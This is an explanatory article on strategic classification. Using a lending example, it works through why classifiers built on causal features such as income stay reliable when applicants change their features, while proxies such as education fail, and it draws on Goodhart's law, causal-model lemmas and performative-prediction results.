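# Causal features as predictors that stay reliable when people respond to a classifier

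## What happens when people respond to a classifier?

Strategic classification is the area of machine learning that deals with people who know the rule that will judge them and act on that knowledge. The rule, called a classifier, takes a description of a person and returns a yes or a no, such as whether to approve a loan. Developers normally fit it to past records and assume that future cases will resemble them. But people who know which features (the recorded facts about them) lead to a yes have a reason to change those features, and once they do, the patterns in the old records may no longer hold. One proposed remedy is to predict only from features that cause the outcome, because the relation between a cause and its effect should still hold after people change their features.

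This worry is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, a maxim from financial policy, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied it to school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with children's success at school, so it should help an admissions office predict success until parents learn it is being used and buy books they don't read. Institutions such as credit scorers often keep their rules secret to prevent this. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. They instead assume the rule is public and ask how accurate it can be.

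### A lender and its applicants

Take a lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay. It can see the applicant's income and level of education, an example from Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. The lender moves first and publishes its rule. Applicants read the rule and change their features if they find that worthwhile, and the lender then applies the rule to the features as they now stand. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, each applicant picks the best response:

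x' = argmax f(x') − c(x, x')

The applicant's features before any change are x, and x' is a set of features the applicant might have instead. The lender's decision on those new features is f(x'), which is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The cost of getting from x to x' is c(x, x'), measured in the same units as the value of the decision, and it is zero for someone who changes nothing. "Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible, so the applicant picks the set of features within reach for which the decision minus the cost is largest.

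An applicant whom the rule already approves does best to change nothing. A refused applicant looks for the lowest-cost change that wins approval, and makes it only if it costs less than 2, the difference between a refusal (−1) and an approval (+1). Góis and colleagues instead count a refusal as 0 and an approval as δ, so no applicant accepts a cost above δ. They treat δ as the applicant's budget, which is larger for people to whom the loan matters more.

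Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the lender approves incomes of 40,000 and above, and each extra 5,000 of income costs an applicant 1 unit of effort. Someone who starts at 32,000 can reach the threshold for 1.6 and does so. Someone at 28,000 would have to pay 2.4 and stays put. Everyone who starts between 30,000 and 40,000 ends up at exactly 40,000, and the lender can no longer tell these people from applicants who were there all along. If the good risks are the people who start above 40,000, the lender can repair the damage by publishing a threshold of 50,000, which they can afford to reach and the others cannot. (The good risks now have to pay for a change that nobody would otherwise have asked of them.)

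That repair assumes the extra income doesn't make the applicant better able to repay. Hardt and colleagues make the same kind of assumption throughout. They measure accuracy against the applicant's original features, so every change counts as gaming in their model. This is right for books that nobody reads, but it looks wrong for income, because a person who really earns more is better able to repay.

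The best evidence on how people respond to a classifier comes from a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). Participants used a phone app that imitated digital lenders and recorded their calls, texts and app use. The app offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them from those records as, say, high earners. Some participants saw only the offer. Others also saw the formula in everyday language, including how many shillings they would gain or lose for every ten texts. Standard machine-learning rules predicted 23 percent worse on average when participants could see the formula, compared with about 8 percent worse for rules designed to account for how hard each behaviour is to change.

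Cost mattered much as the model would suggest. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, let the cost of a change grow with the square of its size and estimated a cost coefficient for outgoing calls about fourteen times the one for outgoing texts. Individuals fit the model much less well. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that participants who knew the formula tended to move in the right direction but differed widely in how far they went, and that those who did not know it often failed to move in the right direction. Outside experiments, few people have full information about the rule, as Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), notes. The best-response formula describes individual applicants poorly, though it is a fair guide to which way a population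 will move.

### Causes, proxies and interventions

Nothing in the formula distinguishes a real rise in income from an attic of unread books. For that the lender needs a model of what causes what, and most of this literature uses structural causal models. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define one as a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some noise. For the lending case two equations do most of the work:

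education = g(status, noise)

repayment = h(income, status, noise)

"Status" is the applicant's socioeconomic status, which the lender does not observe. The equations can be drawn as a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: income → repayment, status → repayment and status → education.

Income is a causal feature, or causal parent, of repayment because the lender observes it and it directly affects the outcome. Status is a hidden common cause of education and repayment, so the two are correlated in the lender's records even though neither directly causes the other. Education is therefore a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome without causing it.

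Góis and colleagues assume this graph, and the assumption is debatable. A degree may well raise a person's income, and status surely affects income too, but the graph has no arrow for either effect. Their example shows what follows if lending works this way, and a real lender would have to find out whether it does.

An intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose an applicant earns a degree solely to please the lender. The equation for education no longer applies to this person, but the equation for repayment is unchanged and does not include education, so the chance of repayment stays the same. If the applicant instead takes a better-paid job, the chance of repayment rises, because income is in the repayment equation. Graduates repay more often than other people in both cases, so we need the equations to know that giving people degrees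 would not make them more likely to repay.

When people respond strategically to a classifier, they intervene on their own features. Miller and colleagues call the response improvement if it raises the outcome itself, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. Gaming in this sense need not be dishonest. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) describe an insurer that prices policies by a car's safety features and its colour, both of which correlate with claims. A driver who fits more safety features lowers both the premium and the risk of a claim, while one who picks another colour lowers only the premium.

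Correlations alone are not enough to tell whether a feature causes the outcome or only helps predict it. Miller and colleagues imagine an employer who prefers programmers with many contributions to open-source software. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. The employer's records could look the same either way, but an applicant who starts contributing to get the job becomes a better programmer only if contributing builds skill.

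Knowing which features a rule uses also isn't enough to predict how people will respond to it. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule uses only an effect of the outcome, and people still improve because changing the cause and the effect together is easier for them than changing the effect alone. Distinguishing gaming from improvement requires knowing both the causal graph and how hard each change is to make.

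### Two ways for the data to shift

When people respond, the lender's data can change in two ways. The distribution p(x) describes how common each set of feature values is among applicants, and p(y|x) is the probability of the outcome y, here repayment, among applicants with features x. Their product is the whole distribution of features and outcomes, so any shift in the data is a change in p(x), p(y|x), or both.

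Suppose 200 people apply for loans, and half of them have degrees. Of the 100 graduates, 80 repay, and of the 100 others, 40 do. The lender announces that it will approve only graduates, so 50 of the others get a cheap degree. Their incomes and status don't change, so if these 50 are typical of the group they came from, 20 of them will repay. There are now 150 graduates, of whom 100 repay, and the repayment rate among graduates has dropped from 80 percent to 67. Degrees have become more common, which changes p(x), and graduates have become less likely to repay, which changes p(y|x). Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) derive this in general form in *Causal Strategic Classification*, showing that people who change a proxy keep their old outcomes, so the outcomes at their new feature value become a mixture.

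Suppose the lender uses high income instead of the degree, with the same figures, and fifty low earners find better-paid work. If high income gives whoever has it an 80 percent chance of repaying, 40 of the 50 will repay. The lender then sees 150 high earners, of whom 120, still 80 percent, repay. High income has become more common, but a high earner's chance of repaying hasn't changed. This is covariate shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of instances while the distribution of labels given an instance stays the same. The example assumes that new high earners repay at the same rate as existing ones. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that a classifier restricted to causal features is subject only to covariate shift, provided that the hidden causes are independent of the causal features.

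Covariate shift is the milder problem because the old records still contain the right probabilities, though they may have too few examples of the kind of applicant who has now become common. When p(y|x) changes, the old records are misleading and may reveal little about the new relation. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) identifies this lack of information as the main difficulty for tabular data. Björkegren and colleagues warn that work on covariate shift commonly assumes that p(y|x) is fixed, whereas the manipulation they study changes it.

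Statisticians had been working on a similar problem that did not involve strategic applicants. They use the word "environment" for a setting or period that generates data with its own distribution. The months before the lender publishes its rule are one environment, and the months after are another. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variable except the outcome itself. This property can fail when some direct causes are missing from the set, as they are for the lender, which cannot see status.

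A set of features is invariant if, given those features, the outcome has the same distribution in every environment considered. The definition that Kühne and colleagues use does not mention causes, so an invariant set need not consist of causal features. The usefulness of invariance also depends on which environments are considered. If a lender's records all come from years in which nobody responded to a classifier, and those years are otherwise alike, every set of features is invariant, including sets that contain education.

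In the lending example, the lender's own announcement caused the shift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, used the term performative prediction for all cases in which a deployed model changes the data it is then judged on. Strategic classification is the special case in which people adjust their features. Performative prediction also occurs when a bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

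A causal classifier uses only causal features, while an all-feature classifier also uses proxies. The claim examined here is that when people respond strategically to a causal classifier, the probability of the outcome given the causal features stays the same, and that the classifier therefore remains reliable where an all-feature classifier would not. To a lender, "reliable" could mean that the relation between income and repayment holds, that the share of wrong decisions stays the same, or that no other classifier would do better once people have responded. The relation can hold while errors become more common, and a classifier with a steady error rate can still do worse than another classifier.

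## Why should a classifier built on causes outlast one built on proxies?

Whether a lender rewards degrees or income, people who share a feature value after responding may have started with different values. The case for causal features therefore depends on what carries over when people change a feature. People who acquire a proxy keep their old chance of repaying, while people who acquire a cause carry over only the causes of repayment that the lender can't see. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove two lemmas that state this difference precisely, and a small example is enough to explain both.

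### One cause and one proxy

Take the lender's graph again: income and status affect repayment, and status affects education. Let each variable be 0 or 1. Income, x_c, is 1 for a high earner, and status, u, is 1 for high status. The two are independent, and each is 1 with probability one half. The chance of repayment is

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3x_c + 0.5u

A low earner with low status therefore repays 10 percent of the time, and a high earner with high status 90 percent. The lender sees degrees but not status. At every income level, 90 percent of people either have both a degree and high status or have neither. These numbers are invented, and were chosen to make the hidden cause stronger than the visible one.

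A graduate has high status with probability 0.9, so a high-earning graduate repays with probability 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. The same calculation gives the other figures in the "before" column.

| Income | Degree | Share of applicants before | Chance of repaying before | Chance of repaying once everyone has a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 25% | 15% | (nobody left) |
| High | No | 25% | 45% | (nobody left) |
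| Low | Yes | 25% | 55% | 35% |
| High | Yes | 25% | 85% | 65% |

Suppose the lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. Every graduate clears that threshold and nobody else does, so the all-feature classifier decides by the degree alone, even though it also has the applicant's income. Its approvals are right for 85 percent of high-earning graduates and 55 percent of low-earning ones. Among applicants without degrees, its refusals are right for 55 percent of high earners and 85 percent of low earners. Overall, 70 percent of its decisions are right.

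The causal classifier uses only income. Half of the people at each income level have high status, so high earners repay 65 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.25) and low earners 35 percent. The classifier approves the high earners and is right 65 percent of the time. As long as nobody responds to the classifier, ignoring the degree lowers its accuracy by five percentage points.

### People who acquire a proxy keep their outcomes

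For a classifier f that uses only proxies x_r, Lemma 1 gives the distribution of outcomes among people who have some value x_r' after responding to f. The symbols p and p_f denote probabilities before and after the response. The origins of x_r' are the starting values from which people end up at x_r', including x_r' itself if the people already there stay put.

Begin by splitting the people now at x_r' according to where they came from:

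p_f(y | x_r') = Σ p_f(x_r | x_r') · p_f(y | x_r, x_r')

The sum runs over the origins x_r. (Horowitz and Rosenfeld write an integral, because their features are continuous.)

The last factor is the chance of outcome y for someone who started at x_r and is now at x_r'. Two assumptions allow the proof to replace it with p(y | x_r), the original chance of y at the starting value. First, a proxy has no effect on the outcome, so changing it does not change y. Second, people's new values depend only on the features they start with, so a lender who knows x_r learns nothing more about y from x_r'.

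The other factor is the share of the people now at x_r' who came from x_r. Everyone at an origin makes the same move, again because the response depends only on features, so this share is p(x_r) divided by p_f(x_r'), the total from all the origins. Putting the pieces together gives Lemma 1:

p_f(y | x_r') = Σ [p(x_r) / p_f(x_r')] · p(y | x_r)

The new rate is an average of the old rates, in which each origin counts in proportion to the number of people it sent.

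In the example, suppose degrees become so cheap that everyone without one gets one. Half of the degree holders are then original graduates, who repay 70 percent of the time, and half are newcomers, who repay 30 percent of the time. The lender approves every applicant because they all have degrees, and half of them default. The classifier's accuracy falls from 70 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

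Some people find it harder than others to change their features, as the Kenyan experiment found. Fewer people then move from some origins, and the weights change accordingly, but this affects the lemma little if the differences are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same features. The assumption that outcomes don't change is less secure, because it depends on what people change, and a rule that uses only proxies doesn't determine that. The course that leads to the degree might also lead to a better job. Miller and colleagues give an example of a rule that uses only an effect of the outcome and still leads people to improve. In their example, the average outcome rises by exactly the size of the interaction term in the cost function.

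Where Lemma 1 does hold, Horowitz and Rosenfeld conclude (their Corollary 1) that a lender that knows how people respond can find the best proxy classifier without collecting new data. Everything on the right-hand side of the formula comes from the old distribution except the list of origins, which the lender can work out from how people respond.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) derives a correction of this sort for models that predict a number. Suppose the effort needed to change a feature grows with the square of the change. People then change each feature in proportion to its slope (the weight the model gives it), which raises their score in proportion to the slope squared. The resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks slopes to avoid overfitting, penalises exactly that sum, so there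 is a reason to use it here even when overfitting is not a concern. However, the standard penalty is wrong if the effort depends on the percentage change in a feature.

So a well-informed lender can anticipate the damage and limit it, but can't recover the lost information. When the newcomers and the original graduates all hold the same degree, collecting more records of graduates won't help the lender tell them apart.

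### People who acquire a cause get new outcomes

Now let the classifier use only the causal features x_c. For Lemma 2, split the people who end up at x_c' by their hidden cause:

p_f(y | x_c') = Σ p_f(u | x_c') · p(y | x_c', u)

The sum is over the values of u. The last factor has no subscript f because we assume that the outcome depends only on x_c and u, and in the same way for someone who has just reached x_c' as for someone who was always there. Kühne and colleagues state the corresponding condition in their model, that people may intervene on features but nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. An applicant who arranges for a relative to cover the instalments would violate this condition.

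What remains is to find out who is at x_c'. The reasoning behind Lemma 1 applies to the hidden cause as it did to the outcome, since moving doesn't change u:

p_f(u | x_c') = Σ [p(x_c) / p_f(x_c')] · p(u | x_c)

Here the sum runs over the origins of x_c', and the step assumes that the response depends on x_c alone. Then comes the assumption that does most of the work. If the hidden cause is independent of the causal features, p(u | x_c) is simply p(u) at every origin (if high status also raised income, it would not be). The weights add up to one, so the average is p(u) as well, and

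p_f(y | x_c') = Σ p(u) · p(y | x_c', u)

The right-hand side does not depend on f, so it is the same for a classifier that nobody responds to. For such a classifier, the left-hand side is the original relation between x_c and y. That relation therefore stays the same when people respond to any classifier that uses only causal features (Lemma 2). Only the frequencies of the feature values can change, so the resulting shift is covariate shift (Corollary 2).

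With causal features, people from different starting points mix as they do with proxies. The mixing is harmless because the groups have the same make-up of hidden causes, and the outcome is generated afresh from the new income and the old status. With proxies, each group brings its own repayment rate.

If every low earner finds better-paid work, half of them will have high status, as half of the original high earners do, so they will repay at the same 65 percent rate. The lender will approve everyone and be right 65 percent of the time, as before. Repayment in the whole population will also rise from 50 percent to 65 percent, whereas the rush for degrees left it at 50 percent.

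Accuracy stays steady partly because of the numbers chosen. Approving a high earner and refusing a low earner are each right 65 percent of the time, so accuracy doesn't depend on how many people move from one group to the other. Lemma 2 guarantees only that the repayment rate at each income stays the same. The overall error rate could still change if the classifier were more reliable at one income than at the other.

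The assumption that the response depends on x_c alone is easy to overlook. Suppose only low earners with degrees raise their incomes, because a degree makes better-paid work easier to find. Nine in ten of them have high status, and they repay 85 percent of the time once they become high earners. The repayment rate among all high earners rises from 65 percent to about 72, and among the remaining low earners it falls from 35 percent to 15. Income and status were independent until the lender published its rule, and the response linked them. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's setting excludes this by assuming that the cost of a change depends only on how far people move and not on where they start, which is probably untrue of real labour markets.

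When the assumptions do hold, the lender can use the causal classifier without estimating the costs, a practical advantage that the accuracy figures don't show. Lemma 2 holds for any costs that don't bring u into the response, whereas the corrections available for proxies all require the lender to know how people will respond. Kühne and colleagues add that if people care about an intervention only for its effect on the prediction, a classifier built on causes gives them no reason to tamper with anything other than those causes.

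### When only some people respond

The all-feature classifier loses the most accuracy when everyone gets a degree. Suppose only a fraction q of the people without degrees get one, and that they are typical of that group. The lender used to refuse these people and was right 70 percent of the time; now it approves them and is right 30 percent of the time. People without degrees are half of all applicants, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 70 − 20q percent. The causal classifier stays at 65 percent whatever share of low earners responds to it, provided those who respond are typical in status. The all-feature classifier is therefore more accurate than the causal one until a quarter of the people without degrees have got one.

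If a lender refits its classifier after everyone has a degree, it will find the rates in the last column of the table, which are 35 percent for low earners and 65 percent for high earners. These are the rates for income alone, so refitting produces the causal classifier. But then a degree no longer helps anyone get a loan. If later applicants stop getting degrees just to qualify for loans, the degree becomes informative again, and a lender that keeps refitting on the latest records can alternate between using the degree and ignoring it.

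The same numbers show a problem in how Horowitz and Rosenfeld interpret their Lemma 3, which covers classifiers that use causes and proxies together. The lemma weights each value of the hidden cause by how common it is among people who end up with a given set of features, relative to the whole population. They take weights close to one as a sign that covariate shift approximately holds. Before the response, 90 percent of graduates have high status, against 50 percent of all applicants, so the weight for high status is 1.8. Once everyone has a degree, the weight is one, yet a high-earning graduate's chance of repaying has dropped from 85 percent to 65. A weight of one means that the features no longer carry any information about status, whereas the relation between features and repayment stays the same if the weights keep their old values.

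### The same idea in economics

Long before anyone trained a classifier, economists worried about relations that fail when policy changes. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, used Ragnar Frisch's term "autonomy" for the extent to which a relation continues to hold when other parts of the system change. For example, on a flat, dry road the position of a car's accelerator predicts its top speed very accurately, but that relation can fail as soon as any working part changes, while the laws of friction still hold. Goodhart's law dates from 1975, after several central banks had targeted whichever measure of money had the steadiest relation to national income, and the relations they chose had then broken down worst. As Goodhart (2006) words it, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By Goodhart's own account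 in *Goodhart's law* (2018), this was meant as a throwaway line and was based on limited observation. In what became known as the Lucas critique, *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that an econometric model is made up of people's decision rules, which people choose in light of the policy they face, so a new policy changes the model. A good record of short-term forecasts is therefore no evidence that a model can predict what a new policy will do.

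In Haavelmo's terms, the relation between degrees and repayment is "confluent", meaning that it comes from combining other relations. It holds only while status shapes both education and repayment, and it fails when applicants start getting degrees for a different reason. The repayment equation is more autonomous because it doesn't depend on how people come by their degrees. But Haavelmo treats equations as more or less autonomous relative to some class of changes, and warns that two equations of identical form can differ in autonomy. A close fit to the lender's records therefore can't show that the repayment equation will hold. Lucas's argument also casts doubt on the equation, because repaying a loan is a decision. Borrowers who learn that the lender looks only at income may take less care to keep a clean repayment record, and the equation that Lemma 2 holds fixed would then change with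 the lender's rule.

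## Does a stable relationship guarantee stable accuracy?

Under Lemma 2, the repayment rate at each income stays fixed, but the lender's error rate also depends on how many applicants have each income, which changes when people respond. In the example with one cause and one proxy, the error rate stayed the same only because the causal classifier was equally reliable for high and low earners.

### When the error does stay the same

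Suppose the lender predicts an amount, such as how much an applicant will pay back in a year, and the amount follows

Y = g(causes) + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of the causes. A lender that knows g predicts g(causes), so its error for each applicant is that applicant's noise. People who raise their income raise the amount and the prediction equally, and the error stays where it was. Kühne and colleagues conclude that the expected squared error equals the variance of the noise under every response their model allows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 500, the expected squared error is 250,000 before people respond and 250,000 afterwards.

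This requires the noise to be independent of the causes. If high earners' payments vary more than low earners', the error grows as people earn more, even though g still holds. The lender also has to know g, and in practice it estimates g from a sample. Kühne and colleagues simulated an opponent that alters features either to make the predictor's squared error as large as possible or to push its predictions down. When the equations were linear and the predictor exact, the causal predictor's error was the same however strong the interventions were. A predictor that used every feature did well against weak interventions but much worse against strong ones. When the equations were nonlinear and the predictor came from a finite sample, the causal predictor's error rose gradually as the interventions got stronger, because the opponent could push features towards values where the fitted function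 was inaccurate. Larger training samples made this increase smaller.

### Why yes-or-no outcomes are different

A yes-or-no outcome can't have noise of this kind unless everyone's outcome is equally uncertain. If an applicant repays with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. When applicants' repayment probabilities change, the expected error changes too, even if the lender knows every probability exactly.

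Where people move also tends to hurt accuracy. Everyone who moves stops at the decision boundary, because going further would take more effort. Góis and colleagues point out that the estimated chance of repaying there equals the lender's threshold τ. If the classifier is causal and Lemma 2 holds, a share τ of these people repay.

Refusing an applicant whose chance of repaying is p is right with probability 1 − p. If the applicant moves to the boundary and is approved, that decision is right with probability τ. The move therefore raises the lender's expected accuracy only if p is greater than 1 − τ. A lender that wants as few mistakes as possible on its old records sets τ at 0.5. Every refused applicant then has p below 0.5, so every move lowers expected accuracy.

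In one example, a third of applicants are at each of three income levels, and their chances of repaying are 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9. The lender accepts anyone above 0.5, so it refuses the lowest level and accepts the other two. Its decisions are right for 80, 55 and 90 percent of applicants at the three levels, or 75 percent overall. If the lowest group moves up one level, its members repay 55 percent of the time, as expected from Lemma 2, and the lender's accuracy falls to (55 + 55 + 90)/3 = 66.7 percent.

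Suppose instead that the lender accepts only the top level, and people can still move up one level. The middle group moves to the top and repays 90 percent of the time. The lowest group can't reach the top, so it doesn't move, and refusing it is right 80 percent of the time. Accuracy is (80 + 90 + 90)/3 = 86.7 percent.

| How far people can move | Accuracy if the lender accepts the upper two levels | Accuracy if it accepts only the top level |
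|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75% | 71.7% |
| One level | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Two levels | 66.7% | 90% |

The relation between income and repayment is identical in all six cases. Both rules are causal classifiers, but the strict rule, which is less accurate on the old records, is 20 percentage points more accurate once people can move one level. With the lenient rule, a third of all applicants end up with loans they don't repay, compared with about 7 percent under the strict rule. But the strict rule's advantage depends on people responding. If nobody can move, it turns away a middle group, more than half of whom would have repaid.

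### A threshold strict enough to remove all error

Góis and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.6 that, under certain assumptions, a strict enough causal classifier can classify everyone correctly after they respond to it. They assume that the causal features x_c and the hidden cause u together fully determine the outcome. A person repays if a score s(x_c, u) is zero or more, and defaults otherwise. Some values of x_c are then ambiguous, meaning that a person with those features repays for some values of u and defaults for others.

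The theorem requires the ambiguous region to be escapable, meaning that from any point in it, a change of limited size can lead to features at which people repay regardless of their u. The score must be continuous in x_c, and each feature must have a direction, the same for every u, in which changing it never lowers the score. Finally, the cost of a change must equal its length, measured by any L_p norm (a standard family of distance measures). Góis and colleagues define the max-gap as the longest distance anyone in the ambiguous region must move to reach its upper edge. The classifier in the theorem accepts people only at or beyond that edge, and it makes no errors when the budget is at least as large as the max-gap.

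One of their examples, put in terms of lending, shows why. Incomes are spread evenly on a scale from −1 to 1, and half of all applicants have high status, independently of income. High-status people repay if their income is at least −0.5, and low-status people repay only if it is at least 0. The ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0, so the max-gap is 0.5. The lender accepts incomes of 0 and above, and everyone has a budget of 0.5.

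- People who start at 0 or above are accepted as they are, and all of them repay.
- People between −0.5 and 0 can afford to reach 0. They do so, and at that income they repay whatever their status.
- People below −0.5 can't afford to reach 0. The lender refuses them, rightly, because they would default whatever their status.

If budgets grow, some people from the lowest group also reach 0, and they repay once they do. The classifier therefore needs no adjustment when applicants are more determined than the lender expected. With a budget of 0.5, three-quarters of applicants get loans and nobody defaults.

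The same example shows that using only causal features does not guarantee this result. Half of the people in the old records with incomes between −0.5 and 0 repay, so any income threshold in that range gives the same number of errors on those records. The lender could just as well have chosen −0.5. The table compares the two choices with a rule that also uses education, which runs from −1 to 1 for low-status people and from 0 to 2 for high-status people. Góis and colleagues found this rule by searching for the linear classifier with the fewest errors on the old records.

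| Classifier | Wrong decisions before anyone responds | Wrong decisions after, with a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Income only, accept from −0.5 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Income only, accept from 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Income and education, best on old records | 7.7% | 16.2% |

The lenient causal classifier ends up worse than the classifier with the proxy. Both fail because people stop inside the ambiguous region, where low-status applicants default. Góis and colleagues attribute the weakness of classifiers that use proxies to the fact that people can waste their budget on gaming, but that isn't the problem here. If the cost is the sum of the changes in income and education, nobody changes their education, because a unit of education counts for less than a quarter as much in the rule as a unit of income.

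Unlike Lemma 2, Theorem 4.6 also doesn't require status to be independent of income, because nobody's outcome depends on status at the upper edge.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and Naggita, 2025) finds a similar effect when an employer doesn't know the right cut-off exactly. Applicants are qualified if their skill is at least θ, and with effort they can raise it by up to r. Any hiring threshold between θ and θ + r gives zero error, because everyone hired is qualified and every qualified person can get hired. An employer that doesn't know θ exactly should therefore err on the high side. The lender's example shows the same asymmetry. With a budget of 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0 makes the lender wrongly refuse 2.5 percent of applicants, whereas a threshold of −0.1 makes it wrongly approve 15 percent.

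### What the simulations add

Theorem 4.6 doesn't cover budgets smaller than the max-gap. With such a budget δ, the strict causal classifier in the lending example is wrong for a share (0.5 − δ)/4 of applicants, the high-status people who would have repaid but can't reach the threshold. At a budget of 0.2, that is 7.5 percent, compared with about 6.3 percent for the best linear classifier, which gives some weight to education. Góis and colleagues show that the causal classifier becomes the best linear one when the budget reaches a third, well below the max-gap, but it still misjudges about 4 percent of applicants at that point.

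In their main simulations, the causal feature and the noise in the proxy follow normal distributions, and the hidden cause takes two values. The researchers couldn't use the usual gradient methods to find the best classifier, because people respond differently to each candidate. Instead, they tried a grid of linear classifiers, let the simulated people respond to each one, and kept the one with the fewest errors. As the budget grew, the best classifier gradually gave the proxy less weight and eventually gave it none, whereas in the worked example the best rule switches abruptly.

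They then chose classifiers for one budget and tested them on another, which is closer to a real lender's position. When people's budget was larger than expected, the causal classifier remained the best available, and the classifier that used the proxy made more errors. The causal classifier made no errors once the budget it was designed for reached the max-gap.

The researchers also ran a test with real incomes and ages from a public credit-risk dataset, using income as the causal feature and age as the proxy. Age is an unrealistic example of a feature applicants would change, but the researchers only needed one that correlates with the hidden cause. The results had the same pattern. However, the researchers generated both the hidden cause and the repayments from their own equations, so this tests the theorem on a realistic spread of incomes. None of these simulations tests whether real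 repayment has a bounded ambiguous region.

### How much the theorem assumes

A bounded region is a strong assumption for lending. It requires an income above which everyone repays, regardless of their other characteristics, but some borrowers with high incomes still fall ill, divorce or commit fraud. In the three-level example, 10 percent of people at the top level default, so accuracy can't rise above 90 percent no matter how strict the lender is or how hard people try.

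The theorem also requires the hidden cause to have limited influence. In the main simulations, the hidden cause takes two values, which produce two income cut-offs. The max-gap is the distance between these cut-offs, and it equals the weight of the hidden cause divided by the weight of income. If the hidden cause instead followed a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, some people at every income would have a status low enough to default, so the theorem would not apply.

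Even where a safe income exists, everyone in the ambiguous region must be able to reach it, because the lender mistakenly refuses anyone who would have repaid but has too small a budget to get there. Góis and colleagues list as limitations their assumptions that this region is bounded and that everyone in it can make the required effort. For outcomes that stay random everywhere, they prove only a bound on the causal classifier's loss, and that bound includes a term for ignoring the proxies.

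Theorem 4.6 is best read as a proof that a stricter rule can make people's responses benefit the lender. The zero applies only to the idealised case, but the stricter rule still gains 20 points in the three-level example, where no income is safe.

### Stable under retraining is not the same as best

A lender that refits its classifier after every response may find that each new classifier provokes a new response. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that refitting gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every candidate is judged on the data that the candidate itself would produce. With D(f) for the data that result from using f, the two conditions are:

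stable: f minimises Loss(g, D(f)) over all candidates g

optimal: f minimises Loss(g, D(g)) over all candidates g

According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), if nothing restricts how predictions influence outcomes, a stable model may not exist, and searching for one can be computationally intractable. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by allowing random mixtures of models. They prove that a broad family of learning algorithms always converges to a stable mixture.

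Causal features let the lender stop refitting after one round, as Kulynych (2022) pointed out early on in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*. If the lender fits an income-only model to its old records, it learns the chance of repaying at each income. By Corollary 2, that chance is the same after people respond, so refitting returns the same model.

The paper's two published abstracts describe the condition differently. In one, Kulynych requires features that directly affect the outcome and states that the model does not need further adaptation. In the other, Kulynych requires features that form a Markov blanket of the outcome and states only that the model might not need further adaptation. A Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that contains all the information the features provide about the outcome. In a causal graph with no hidden variables, it consists of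 the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

The two conditions are equivalent if the lender observes every direct cause and records no effects of the outcome. Otherwise they can differ, and the argument supports the version with direct causes. Kühne and colleagues note that a Markov blanket may contain effects of the outcome that people can alter, so the relation between the blanket and the outcome may change. Hidden causes can also make the two conditions differ. The lender can't see status, so a degree helps it predict repayment even when it knows the applicant's income. The smallest set of recorded features that no other recorded feature would improve on is therefore income and education, and education is the proxy that fails when people respond.

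Direct causes don't guarantee stability by themselves either. The model must be flexible enough to give the right probability at every income. A straight line fitted to a curved relation depends on where most applicants are, so its slope will change when they move. For the income-only classifier to stay stable, the lender must also keep ignoring education each time it refits. As long as decisions depend only on income, degrees remain informative, so a lender free to use both features would start using degrees again at the first refit.

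*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* studies a related problem, the advice that lenders give refused applicants about what to change. If many people follow the advice and the lender then refits its classifier, the decision boundary can move, and applicants who followed the advice may be refused again. The paper proves that this can happen when the recommended actions change non-causal features or are influenced by them. For example, a degree can influence the action of finding better-paid work by making such work easier to find.

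A causal classifier can be a poor choice even when all the conditions hold and it is stable. In the three-level example, the lender that accepts the upper two levels sees its accuracy fall to 66.7 percent. It refits and finds that 55 percent of people at the middle level repay and 90 percent at the top. Both figures are above 50 percent, so it keeps the same rule. Accepting only the top level would have given 86.7 percent accuracy, but the lender can't discover this by refitting, because refitting compares classifiers on data from people who have already responded to the current rule. On those data, accepting only the top level looks worse because it rejects the middle level, where most people repay.

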